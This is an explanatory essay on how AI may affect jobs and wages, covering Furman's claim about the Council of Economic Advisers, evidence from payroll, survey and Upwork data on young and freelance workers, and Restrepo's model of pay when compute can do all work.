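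Furman (2026) explained what he meant in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* after many of his friends and former colleagues objected. The Council of Economic Advisers has about 35 people, including around ten senior economists and ten junior staff. He believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did under him. In the 1990s, he was a junior staffer there, tracking economic data, writing short memos and working on speeches. He thinks AI could do 95% of that job under the direction of senior economists. The other 5% was accompanying the chairman, Joseph Stiglitz, on trips and doing things like getting him a new tie after he spilled something on his.

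Some people replied that AI could replace the chair more easily than the staff. Furman disagrees because the chair spends most of the day in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress, whereas junior staff mostly write analyses on a computer and email them. He thinks seniority and intelligence have little effect on how easily someone can be replaced. In his view, most junior staffers at the National Economic Council (NEC), another White House office, are safer than some senior economists at the CEA because the NEC staffers run meetings and build coalitions. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* makes a similar point about organisations in general, which also have to allocate authority and settle conflicts.

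Furman writes that his claim is "not complete automation", since people would still deal with the press and Congress and test their ideas on economists elsewhere. He is describing what the CEA did in the past, and considers what such an office should do in future a different and more important question. He says only that his view is "not so obviously wrong". He has done both the junior and the senior job, so his guess is informed, but nobody has run the CEA with ten people and AI.

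Claudia Sahm, who worked at the CEA under Furman, thinks he is counting the wrong output. She argues that the most important thing the CEA does is stop bad ideas, which AI models often fail to point out, 凤凰网 reports. Staff economists on leave from a university can say no to a president more easily than political appointees can. The Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo at the CEA in the 1960s against using atomic bombs to widen the Panama Canal. A count of reports and briefings would treat that memo the same as any other. Furman's ten people could still write such a memo, but fewer people would be there to notice the problem.

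In *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026), Jared Bernstein, who chaired the CEA under President Biden, says busy officials want to know how a report on jobs or prices fits the president's plans that day. He doubts that AI will ever be good at reading a room. This objection is weaker, because Furman would keep people for the meetings.

Casey Mulligan, the chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, built AI tools at two federal offices. Irwin quotes him as saying that the offices then needed more economists because better and faster research increased the demand for it. If ten people with AI can do the work of 35, then 35 people with AI can do the work of more than 120. As with the tax advisers, the number of jobs depends on whether anyone wants that much more of the product.

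Sahm also asks where senior economists will come from if nobody hires junior ones. Furman's former staff, for instance, went on to run economic policy at the Treasury and to found a budget research centre at Yale. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* presents a model in which bundling tasks together can protect the top job while the less expert role below it disappears.

An employer may replace juniors with machines even if it will need experts later. *The Broken Job Ladder* (Zhang, 2026) models firms in which juniors learn judgment by doing routine work under supervision. Before AI, that training cost nothing extra because somebody had to do the routine work anyway. Suppose a junior costs $80,000 a year and a machine does the same work for $20,000. Hiring the junior now means paying an extra $60,000 a year to train her, and a competitor can hire her away once she has learned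 the job. Each firm therefore wants experienced people but would rather another firm paid to train them.

### What people may keep for themselves

The economist Daniel Susskind assumes that machines will eventually do every economically useful task more productively than people, and asks what paid work would be left. He finds three limits to automation but thinks each may weaken.

Comparative advantage is the economic limit on replacing people. Susskind worries that it guarantees them some work but not a decent wage, as in the example of Anna and Ben. In some of his models, machines push people into a shrinking set of tasks until their wages fall to zero.

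People may also prefer that a human does the work. Computers have been able to beat the world chess champion since 1997, but chess fans still want to watch people play. Customers pay extra for hand-made furniture, and a dying patient may want company from someone who can feel sympathy, not just recognise suffering. But preferences can change. Susskind doubts that patients will still insist on a human doctor if machines become much better, and audiences might come to prefer music made by AI. Professionals may overestimate how much their clients value dealing with a person. Many people who used to sit down with an accountant now use tax software, because they only wanted a finished tax return.

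Susskind's moral limit covers decisions that people think a human *ought* to make, such as sentencing a defendant or firing a weapon. Some people think this because they believe a human will decide better or explain the decision more clearly, but that argument fails if machines become better at both. Others believe that only a person can be responsible for such a decision, or that a defendant has a right to be judged by a fellow human. Better machines cannot refute this second view, although Susskind expects it to become harder to maintain if they produce much better results.

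The last two limits probably protect only a modest part of office work, because customers seldom know or care who reconciled a supplier's invoices. These limits matter more in medicine, teaching and the courts, where the law may also require a human.

### How fast firms adopt AI

Even when replacing people would be profitable, firms may take a long time to do it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting those products. Invention can be very fast, but adoption depends on how quickly people and organisations change their habits, rules and structures. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

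The standard example is electrification, which Serôdio notes went on for forty years before the productivity gains showed up, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor kept the old shafts, belts and floor plan. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

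Tractors also spread slowly. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that farmers in the Wheat Belt adopted them in the 1920s, but that tractors took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt. Early tractors were suited to a narrow range of jobs, and farmers elsewhere had to wait for more general models.

People who expect faster adoption reply that AI agents need much less reorganisation. A factory owner had to rebuild the factory, whereas an agent can use the email, documents and programs that an office already has. Unlike the early tractor, an agent is general-purpose from the start. A supplier can also deliver a better version to every customer overnight. The agent could even do some of the reorganising, such as writing down procedures or connecting old databases.

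This reply is strong where the obstacles to adoption are mostly technical, but weaker where a firm has to decide which files the agent may open, who answers for its mistakes and what the remaining staff should do. An agent also cannot look up what employees know but have never written down. Firms that start using agents without reorganising can still miss most of the gain, as the factory with one big motor did.

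Serôdio argues that replacing all workers faces a deeper obstacle because it would mean redesigning the firm itself, which has historically been slow. In his account, companies hire employees because nobody can write a contract that covers every situation, so they pay a wage for the right to tell someone what to do as problems come up. This explains well why companies hire employees instead of contractors, but it is a less convincing reason to prefer employees to AI, which a company can redirect at least as freely as a person.

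Surveys from late 2026 show that many people use AI but few use it intensively. About a quarter of US businesses use it, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

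None of these figures measures how much AI has replaced workers. An employee who asks a chatbot to polish an email twice a year counts as a user in Gallup's survey, and a company that has automated a whole department counts only once in the Census figures. Extreme cases are also lost in averages. In February 2026, according to AI Frontiers, the payments company Block announced that it would cut its workforce from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because it needed fewer people with AI tools.

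The productivity J-curve predicts widespread use with little effect on profit in the early years of a technology. Li and colleagues trace the idea to a 2021 paper by Brynjolfsson and two co-authors. Productivity rises only after firms have spent time and money on new procedures, training and management. Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year. In the first year with AI, ten of them redesign procedures and train colleagues while the other 90 produce 93 units, so measured productivity falls by 7%. A few years later, all 100 are back in production and make 130 units a year. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, like the letter J. The early statistics are misleading because they count the ten people's wages as a cost but leave out the value of the new procedures.

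The theory does not determine how long the dip lasts. Brynjolfsson is unusually confident among economists about AI's impact, according to the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*. But a firm that has bought a useless tool also has costs and no gains, so McKinsey's flat 37% fits both a J-curve and useless tools. Researchers could distinguish the two by tracking whether firms that reorganised early pull ahead of their competitors.

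## What has happened to jobs so far

Payroll records are better evidence than adoption surveys of whether AI has replaced anyone, because they list where people work, their occupations and their ages. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these records to follow millions of US workers up to June 2026. The researchers find no sign that AI has displaced workers across the whole economy, but they suggest that young workers may be giving an early warning. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations.

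### Fewer young people in exposed occupations

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for US firms that together employ more than 26 million people. The main sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, all at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026.

An occupation's exposure is an estimate of how much of its work a language model could do or speed up, whether or not any employer uses one for that work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors mainly use ratings that GPT-4 gave to the tasks in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation involves. They rank the occupations by exposure and divide them into five groups. The most exposed group includes many software developers, and the least exposed includes cleaners and manual labourers.

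Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. Employment in the most exposed group still rose, but by about 4%, which might indicate a mild slowdown.

Since November 2022, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the other three (89 rather than 110 for every 100 young workers in November 2022). About half of that gap is growth the exposed groups missed, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

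The shortfall by the same measure was 15% in July 2025. The headline figures in earlier versions of the paper, 13% and 16%, aren't comparable with the 19% because they came from a statistical model that adjusted for conditions at each firm. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

A shortfall this large among young workers hardly affects total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall and none of the missing workers found another job, total employment would be only about 1.2% lower.

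The gap comes from hiring rather than dismissals. Since 2022, firms have hired fewer people and fewer people have left their jobs, at all ages and levels of exposure to AI. The rate at which young people in exposed occupations left their jobs fell at least as much as the rate for other young workers. If firms had been dismissing them, it would have risen relative to that of the others. Layoff counts do not include graduates whom nobody hires, but the loss of junior posts may eventually leave firms short of experts.

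### Where AI automates the work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the Anthropic Economic Index to distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them, a difference that exposure alone doesn't capture. The index sorts people's conversations with Claude by task and by whether Claude substitutes for the person or complements them.

They then compare occupations by the share of automating use. Occupations one standard deviation higher on this measure, a typical difference between occupations, had about 10% lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds. The figure is 8% with newer data on how people use Claude. The gap shrinks to about 4% for workers in their late twenties and to less than 1% for those over 40. Occupations with more complementary use had slightly higher employment growth among workers over 40. None of the other explanations for the decline obviously predicts this pattern.

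The economists suggest that AI is better at reproducing codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Young people's employment did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on it, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

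In *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI*, Casilli criticizes an earlier version of the study, objecting that a job is more than a sum of tasks and that a prompt doesn't reveal the user's occupation. Most people who ask a chatbot to translate a letter are not translators. Casilli adds that Anthropic has an interest in promoting AI adoption. But the main result doesn't depend on Anthropic's data, and the same pattern appears with five other exposure measures, including one based on conversations with a Microsoft chatbot. Random errors in matching prompts to jobs would also tend to weaken a pattern rather than create one. Casilli's objection is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the exact size of the link with using AI to automate tasks than to dismiss the gap.

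Pay has barely changed in response to AI. Starting salaries for young people show no clear relationship with how exposed their jobs are to AI, perhaps because employers find it easier to leave a post empty than to offer less for it. The data cover only base pay, so they would not show cuts to bonuses or share awards.

### Interest rates, remote work and education

The best-known critics of the study are two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), who reply to it in *Looking for the Ladder*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. They argue, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), that the job market for young workers began to deteriorate before ChatGPT was widely available, when the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates sharply to cool the economy. Curto Millet told The Logic that talk of a "jobs apocalypse"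 is "not well supported in evidence." Google sells AI and has an interest in not being blamed for unemployment, but anyone can check when the downturn and the rate rises began.

Higher interest rates would explain the gap only if they hurt exposed occupations more than others. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his co-authors replied that existing evidence does not support this. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. But their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly picks up effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected offices.

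A general hiring slowdown could also produce this gap, because it mainly hurts newcomers rather than people who already have jobs. Exposed occupations often require a degree, so a larger share of their workers start at 22 or later, the age at which the gap appears. But this explanation would not predict the similar gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues find among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

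The pandemic is harder to dismiss as a cause. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Roughly the first 13 reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level. If firms were only correcting for overhiring, the decline should have stopped around the end of 2022. But the decline started more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so something other than generative AI must have caused the first part of it and may have contributed to the rest.

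Remote work might also explain the gap, since beginners are harder to train over video calls and jobs exposed to AI are often easy to do from home. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. The link remains in the ADP data, where it also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller. Lambert and Schindler used job advertisements and online professional profiles instead of payrolls, which may be why the results differ.

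The table shows how much these adjustments matter. Each number is the percentage-point difference in employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds between the most and least exposed groups from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Adjusted for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
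| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Of the three adjustments, only education makes a big difference. With all three, the margin of error for firms in the data since 2018 runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of 3, so the data no longer rule out a gap of zero.

Whether to adjust for education depends on why education matters. If AI is good at what people learn at university, the share of graduates in an occupation partly measures exposure to AI, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect the economists are trying to measure. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, the adjustment is right and the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

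Splitting the occupations by education gives each side some support. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed. A problem specific to graduates can't explain that difference. But where more than 70% have degrees, young people's employment declined overall and exposure made little difference. The job market for young graduates seems weak even where AI can do relatively little of their work.

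### Do the payroll data represent the country?

ADP's sample overrepresents large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers among American employers, as well as workers in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 in the survey, which is too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

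The gap in professional, information and financial services is similar in the two sources, at 23 points in one and 21 in the other. In education, health care and public administration, however, young people in exposed occupations did somewhat worse than others in ADP's data and much better in the survey. The Census Bureau has changed how it weights the survey's respondents, which may account for part of this difference. Another possible explanation is that young people who would once have joined ADP's clients now work for small or new firms that aren't in the sample.

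The finding is therefore fairly solid for white-collar industries, but the 19% shouldn't be applied to the whole country. A separate Census Bureau study of government records found a pattern in the same direction by age and industry. ADP also helps fund the Stanford lab behind the research and may review the paper, but only to protect confidential information.

### Studies that find little effect

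The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the occupational mix, which is how workers are distributed across occupations. If a town with 50 clerks and 50 nurses becomes one with 45 clerks and 55 nurses, the mix has shifted by 5% of the workforce. A technology that eliminated some occupations and created others would make the mix change unusually fast.

In October 2025 the Yale lab found no discernible disruption to the labor market 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). The mix of jobs was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change had sped up before AI was in wide use, according to the key points in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*. The lab has since extended its data through March 2026 and still found no statistically significant fall in employment in the sectors most exposed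 to AI, according to Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* adds that the mix of jobs is changing much as it did when computers and the internet spread.

These results contradict claims that AI is already destroying jobs on a large scale, but they are consistent with the ADP study, which also finds no general displacement. A shortfall equal to about 1% of all workers, spread over dozens of occupations, would be hard to see in the national mix of jobs.

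Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes a study by two researchers at the Economic Innovation Group, who compared unemployment among workers more and less exposed to AI in 2025. They used five measures of exposure. Three showed no difference, and the other two showed a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. Unemployment figures don't count graduates who take a job in a café or stay at university because they can't find office work.

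Danish records let researchers study people who use AI, rather than occupations where people might use it. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys about chatbots to official data on pay and hours in 11 occupations exposed to AI. It found that chatbots had no significant effect on either about two years after ChatGPT appeared. This is good evidence that giving people a chatbot did not quickly change their employment. It is weaker evidence about agents, which were not yet common.

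Workers' own accounts also suggest small effects so far. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a survey of 1,250 employed US adults in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI between 2023 and 2026, while 6% had moved into a role that AI created and 9% had received a promotion connected with it. The survey covered only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost one and was still looking. Workers also can't report jobs that employers decided not to advertise.

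Companies' explanations are no more reliable. Particle.news reports that US technology firms announced 81,747 layoffs in the first quarter of 2026 and blamed AI for nearly half of them, but some analysts think AI has become a convenient excuse. Telling investors that AI made workers unnecessary sounds better than admitting that the company hired too many.

### Freelance markets

Changes should show up first in freelance work. An employer who no longer needs a translator has to dismiss her or wait until she leaves, but a freelancer's client can just not post the next job. Freelance projects are also already separate from other tasks, so clients can give them to AI without first splitting up a job.

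Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The data company Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 categories, including 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell 29.3%.

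AI can't have caused all of this. The whole market shrank by 19.1% in that half-year, so only about 10 percentage points of the entry-level decline are specific to beginners. Translation fell less than IT, even though it is the work on the platform most exposed to AI. The counts are consistent with AI taking small, simple jobs, but also with a weak market in which clients cut minor projects first.

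*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) provides a better comparison, using 2.26 million contracts completed by 49,610 Upwork freelancers between January 2021 and March 2026. It scores each category of work by the share of tasks for which a language model could cut the time at least in half without lowering quality. The score is 0.02 for photography, 0.20 for accounting and 0.80 for legal translation. After ChatGPT appeared, contracts per freelancer fell by about 7% in the most exposed categories relative to unexposed ones. The gap was 9.6% in the last four quarters of the data.

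They mainly wanted to know what clients look for. For each quarter, they built a statistical model to predict how many contracts a freelancer gets, based on how she describes herself, her education and work history, her reputation on the platform, and her hourly rate. They ran the model with all 16 possible combinations of these four kinds of information and averaged how much adding each one changed the prediction. This average, called a Shapley value, measures how much that kind of information matters.

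In the most exposed categories, the combined importance of the first three fell by 7.8%, while that of price rose by 1.1%. Most of the 7.8% fall follows from the method, because the four values have to add up to predicted demand, which fell by about 7%. The rise for price is more informative because it goes against the general decline. Demand also moved toward cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that AI is turning labour into a commodity. If a beginner with AI can write a product description nearly as good as an expert's, the client may as well pay the beginner's rate.

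Experience seems to protect employees, but it has lost some of its value on Upwork. One possible reason is that a client buys only the finished text, while an employer also gets someone who knows the customers and can tell when a request makes no sense. The samples also differ. Siddiq and Zhang included only people who already had contracts in 2022, so they could not observe newcomers. They also had to use profiles as they stood in March 2026, which leaves out freelancers who had closed their accounts, perhaps because they had run out of work.

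OpenAI and Upwork published a more optimistic study, *Work at the Frontier* (2026), on November 10. It finds that demand is shifting toward new combinations of skills and that projects involving AI are larger. Freelancers seem to be getting bigger projects rather than better hourly pay. According to the figures in Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed budgets for AI-related postings were about 52% higher than for others in the same subcategory and month, but advertised hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Freelancers hired by the hour for AI-related work put in about 41% more hours in the first 90 days.

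OpenAI sells the technology and Upwork earns its money from freelance contracts, so both benefit if people believe that AI creates work. The larger problem is that the study only compares AI-related jobs on Upwork with other jobs on Upwork. If a shop owner who used to pay $100 for a product description now asks ChatGPT, that job disappears from the data, and the average budget of the remaining jobs goes up. The study describes associations and doesn't estimate how many contracts AI has created or destroyed. Huxiu reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, while average revenue per contract fell by 13%.

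### What a causal test would need

All of these studies compare jobs that AI might affect with jobs it probably doesn't. To show that AI caused a gap between the two groups, researchers would have to know what would have happened to the exposed jobs without AI. Exposed jobs also differ from the others in education, pay and location, and any of these could have caused the gap.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can give a misleading estimate of AI's effect on jobs. Firms choose whether to adopt, and a growing company may have both more money for AI and more reason to hire. Competition can also distort the comparison. Suppose two accounting firms each employ 100 people. One adopts AI, cuts its prices and wins clients from the other. It grows to 105 employees while its rival shrinks to 85. A researcher who compares them would conclude that AI created 20 extra jobs at the adopter,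 even though the two firms together have lost 10.

Another difficulty is that firms may change their hiring plans before they deploy any AI, as Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) points out. An employer who expects to need fewer analysts in two years might stop recruiting them now. A comparison of adopters with non-adopters would count that employer as unaffected.

A convincing experiment would give AI agents and help with using them to firms in randomly chosen towns, then track employment for several years at all firms in those towns and in similar towns that didn't receive them. Choosing towns at random would prevent firms' existing growth or decline from systematically biasing the comparison, and counting all firms would include local rivals that lose business. But firms in the other towns could buy the same agents, so the experiment would measure the effect of having more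 AI rather than of having any.

Without an experiment, researchers need better records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would like frequent data on the age and occupation of every worker in the country. They can't connect AI use to individual employers because ADP removes firms' identities from its payroll data. They compared states instead, and found that young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. This pattern is consistent with AI being the cause, but states with heavy Claude use may also have many technology companies, which hired heavily during the pandemic.

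The small total effect so far is weak evidence of what more capable systems will do. For almost all of the period the payroll data cover, the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was below 5%, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three months after the data end. As with the tax advisers, AI that does most of a job may not reduce employment until it can do the rest.

Changes in hiring also take a long time to show up in total employment. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 people for 40 years each, so that 25 retire and 25 start every year. If it halves its hiring, it loses 12 or 13 jobs a year. After three years, total employment has fallen by less than 4%, although a school-leaver's chance of getting in halved in the first year.

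If better AI begins to replace experienced people, the gap should spread to older workers. Among 26- to 30-year-olds at firms in the ADP data since 2021, employment growth was about 7 percentage points lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. At firms in the data since 2018, the difference for this age group was about 5 points, which is within the margin of error. Neither sample shows a clear gap among workers over 35.

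## Wages and growth if computers can do all work

The payroll data can't show what would happen to pay if AI could do everything, so economists have to model it. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, models the most extreme case, in which computers can do every kind of valuable work. He concludes that people would still earn wages but that nearly all income would eventually go to the owners of compute.

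His assumption is stronger than the capability claim, which covers only cognitive tasks, because in his model computers can also run whatever machinery physical work requires. He counts the energy they need as part of compute. If robots lag far behind software, his conclusions about pay do not apply yet.

### Work by people or by compute

The model has one equation for each kind of work:

X = L + Q/α

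X is the amount of work done, L is the amount people do, Q is the compute firms devote to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If it takes 10 units of compute to replace an hour of human translation, then 5 hours of human translation and 200 units of compute yield 25 hours' worth of translation. If nobody knows how to make a computer translate, α is infinite and compute adds nothing.

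The economy combines all kinds of work into output, Y, with constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output. Markets are competitive, so workers and owners of compute earn what their labour and compute add to output.

Restrepo then makes two assumptions about technology. The first is that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work. This is AGI in the economic sense, meaning that people know how to do all work with compute, although some of it may cost too much to be worthwhile. He applies this even to therapy. An AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour might need an enormous amount of compute, but he doubts that patients would insist on a human.

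He also assumes that compute grows without limit. The world's computers could perform about 10^15 calculations per second in 1980 and 10^18 in 2007, and he estimates their current peak capacity at 10^21.

### Why people don't keep the essential work for themselves

For the economy to keep growing, bottleneck work has to expand or become ever more valuable. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, doing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity while the economy grows, without its price rising indefinitely. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and possibly academic economics. These lists are guesses, since the boundary between the two kinds of work depends on what people will want in the future. The model is easiest to follow if all work is bottleneck work.

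Having people and computers each specialise stops working when compute keeps growing, although comparative advantage seems to imply that they should. In a simple example, an economy needs only food and energy, and its output is 20 × √(food × energy). Producing a unit of either takes one worker or 10 units of compute. All 100 workers grow food and all 1,000 units of compute produce energy, so the economy has 100 units of each good and output is 2,000. One more worker would add about 10 to output and one more unit of compute would add about 1, so the wage is 10 and the price of compute is 1.

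If compute now rises to 100,000 units but all of it stays in energy, the economy produces 10,000 units of energy and still only 100 units of food. Output is 20,000, just 10 times as high although compute has grown 100-fold. Food is now so scarce relative to energy that a farm worker adds 100 to output. The 10 units of compute that could do her job add only 1 to output while they are used in energy.

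Any firm that knows how to farm with computers will therefore move compute into farming. The economy does best when people and compute together produce 5,050 units of each good. Output is then 101,000, five times as much as under specialisation, and the wage is 10 again.

Restrepo notes that this does not contradict the textbook theory of trade. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one produces both goods and its costs set the prices. In his model the larger partner is the stock of compute.

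### Pay in units of compute

Once firms use compute for every kind of work, each worker frees up the compute that would otherwise do her job. A farm worker in the example saves 10 units, which can go to any other use. The economy therefore has its actual compute plus the compute that workers save, and with constant returns to scale, output is proportional to this total:

Y = A × (Q + sum of CEU × H)

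The wage of a person with a given skill is A × CEU, where A is the output that one more unit of compute produces and CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the compute that the person saves. The formula does not include Q. Someone who can do several tasks does the one that saves the most compute, so her CEU is the highest α among those tasks. H is the number of people with a given skill.

In the example, A is 1 and each of the 100 workers has a CEU of 10. With 1,000 units of compute, output is 2,000 and workers receive half of it. With 100,000 units, output is 101,000 and workers still receive 1,000 in total. Each worker earns 10 in both cases, but the labour share falls from 50% to about 1%.

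The amount of computation needed to replicate a skill has little to do with how hard people find it. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) point out that adding up a spreadsheet takes almost no computation, while walking on two legs over uneven ground takes a lot. An accountant might therefore earn less than a roofer if computers could do all work.

Wages in Restrepo's model don't fall to zero, even though Ben's maximum pay for writing letters fell each time computing became cheaper. The price of compute may also fall for a while in the model, but because there is always more for compute to produce, the price settles at A, and wages then settle too.

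The labour share might take a long time to vanish. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity he gives for today's computers. Brain capacity is only a rough guide to α, because an efficient program may need far less computing than a brain for the same job. But he also cites a speculative long-run limit of 10^54 calculations per second, which would make the combined capacity of all human brains negligible.

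Some supplementary work may stay with people forever, because compute is more valuable elsewhere. But firms would keep these workers only if they earned less than the compute that could replace them would cost. The workers would therefore have stable jobs but would not share in the economy's growth.

Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work is supplementary. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this as a prediction, which Restrepo's model doesn't support. Supplementary work is safe from automation only if doing it with compute costs more than paying the people who do it now. Restrepo lists customer support as supplementary, but chatbots can already answer many customers at very little cost.

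### If computers also do the science

Restrepo extends the model to scientific work, which makes all other work more productive. Without it, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute. With it, output grows faster:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

The number β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 20% a year, technology improves by about 10% a year and output grows by about 30%.

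Better technology also raises the value of what workers do. In the extended model, the wage is A × CEU multiplied by the level of technology, so here it would grow by 10% a year. The wage in the food and energy example is constant because that example leaves out scientific progress. The labour share still goes to zero, because output grows three times as fast as pay.

Growth stays steady in this model because compute grows at a fixed rate however rich the economy becomes. Korinek and Suh instead let people save part of their income and invest it in more capital, so a richer economy can build machines faster. They find that automating both production and research can then make growth accelerate until output becomes infinite in finite time. They don't treat this as a literal forecast, since they expect scarce materials or energy to slow growth eventually.

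### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. Suppose they were 1,000, and 1% of workers now move to a zone without AGI, where they produce everything the old way. With constant returns to scale, they produce 10. The rest of the economy loses what these workers were adding, which in a competitive market equals their pay. If total wages had fallen to 800, the economy would lose 8 and gain 10, so somebody could profit by setting up such a zone. Competitive markets leave no such opportunity unused, so total wages must be at least 1,000.

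The theorem rules out a loss for workers as a group, but some of them can still lose a lot. It also compares AGI with an economy that has no compute, which is very different from today's. In *Discussion*, a formal response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give this comparison as a main reason to doubt that workers will benefit. They accept that going from no automation to full automation could make workers better off, but say that getting there from today's partial automation might not.

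The food and energy example shows how large the difference can be. Without computers, the 100 workers would split evenly between the two kinds of work, produce 1,000 in total and earn 10 each. With plenty of computers that could produce energy but not food, the workers would all farm and earn 100 each. Once computers could farm as well, wages would fall by 90%, back to 10. The theorem would still hold, because the workers would earn no less than they did before computers.

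The proof also fails if production needs something scarce besides people and compute. Suppose a farmer grows 10 tonnes of grain on a hectare of land, pays 3 tonnes in rent and keeps 7. After AGI, a company offers the equivalent of 9 tonnes in rent for the same hectare, to install solar panels that power a data centre. A farmer in the no-AGI zone would have to match that offer, so she would keep only 1 tonne even though she can still farm as well as before.

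Restrepo acknowledges this problem, but replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and payments to the owners of scarce resources would still rise. But a higher total is of little use to workers who own no land. Thompson and colleagues give rare earth minerals as another example of a scarce resource, and they warn that the owners of AI systems might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what they contribute.

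### Smooth and abrupt transitions

The effect on workers depends on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. When compute is the limit, people know how to automate many tasks but don't have enough chips. Firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute. Workers gradually move to their remaining tasks, and their pay dips during the move. It then recovers because growing compute elsewhere makes those tasks more valuable. Firms automate a group's last task only when the group's wage has risen to the cost of the compute that would replace those workers. Their pay therefore doesn't drop suddenly, and total wages rise throughout.

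If algorithms are the constraint, compute is plentiful and firms automate a task as soon as somebody finds out how. Employment in that task drops immediately. Pay in the occupation may rise or fall as long as its workers have other tasks to move to, but it always falls when they lose the last one. The farm workers in the example earned 100 because nobody knew how to farm with computers, and their pay falls to 10 on the day somebody finds out. They would never have earned more than 10 if the method had always been available.

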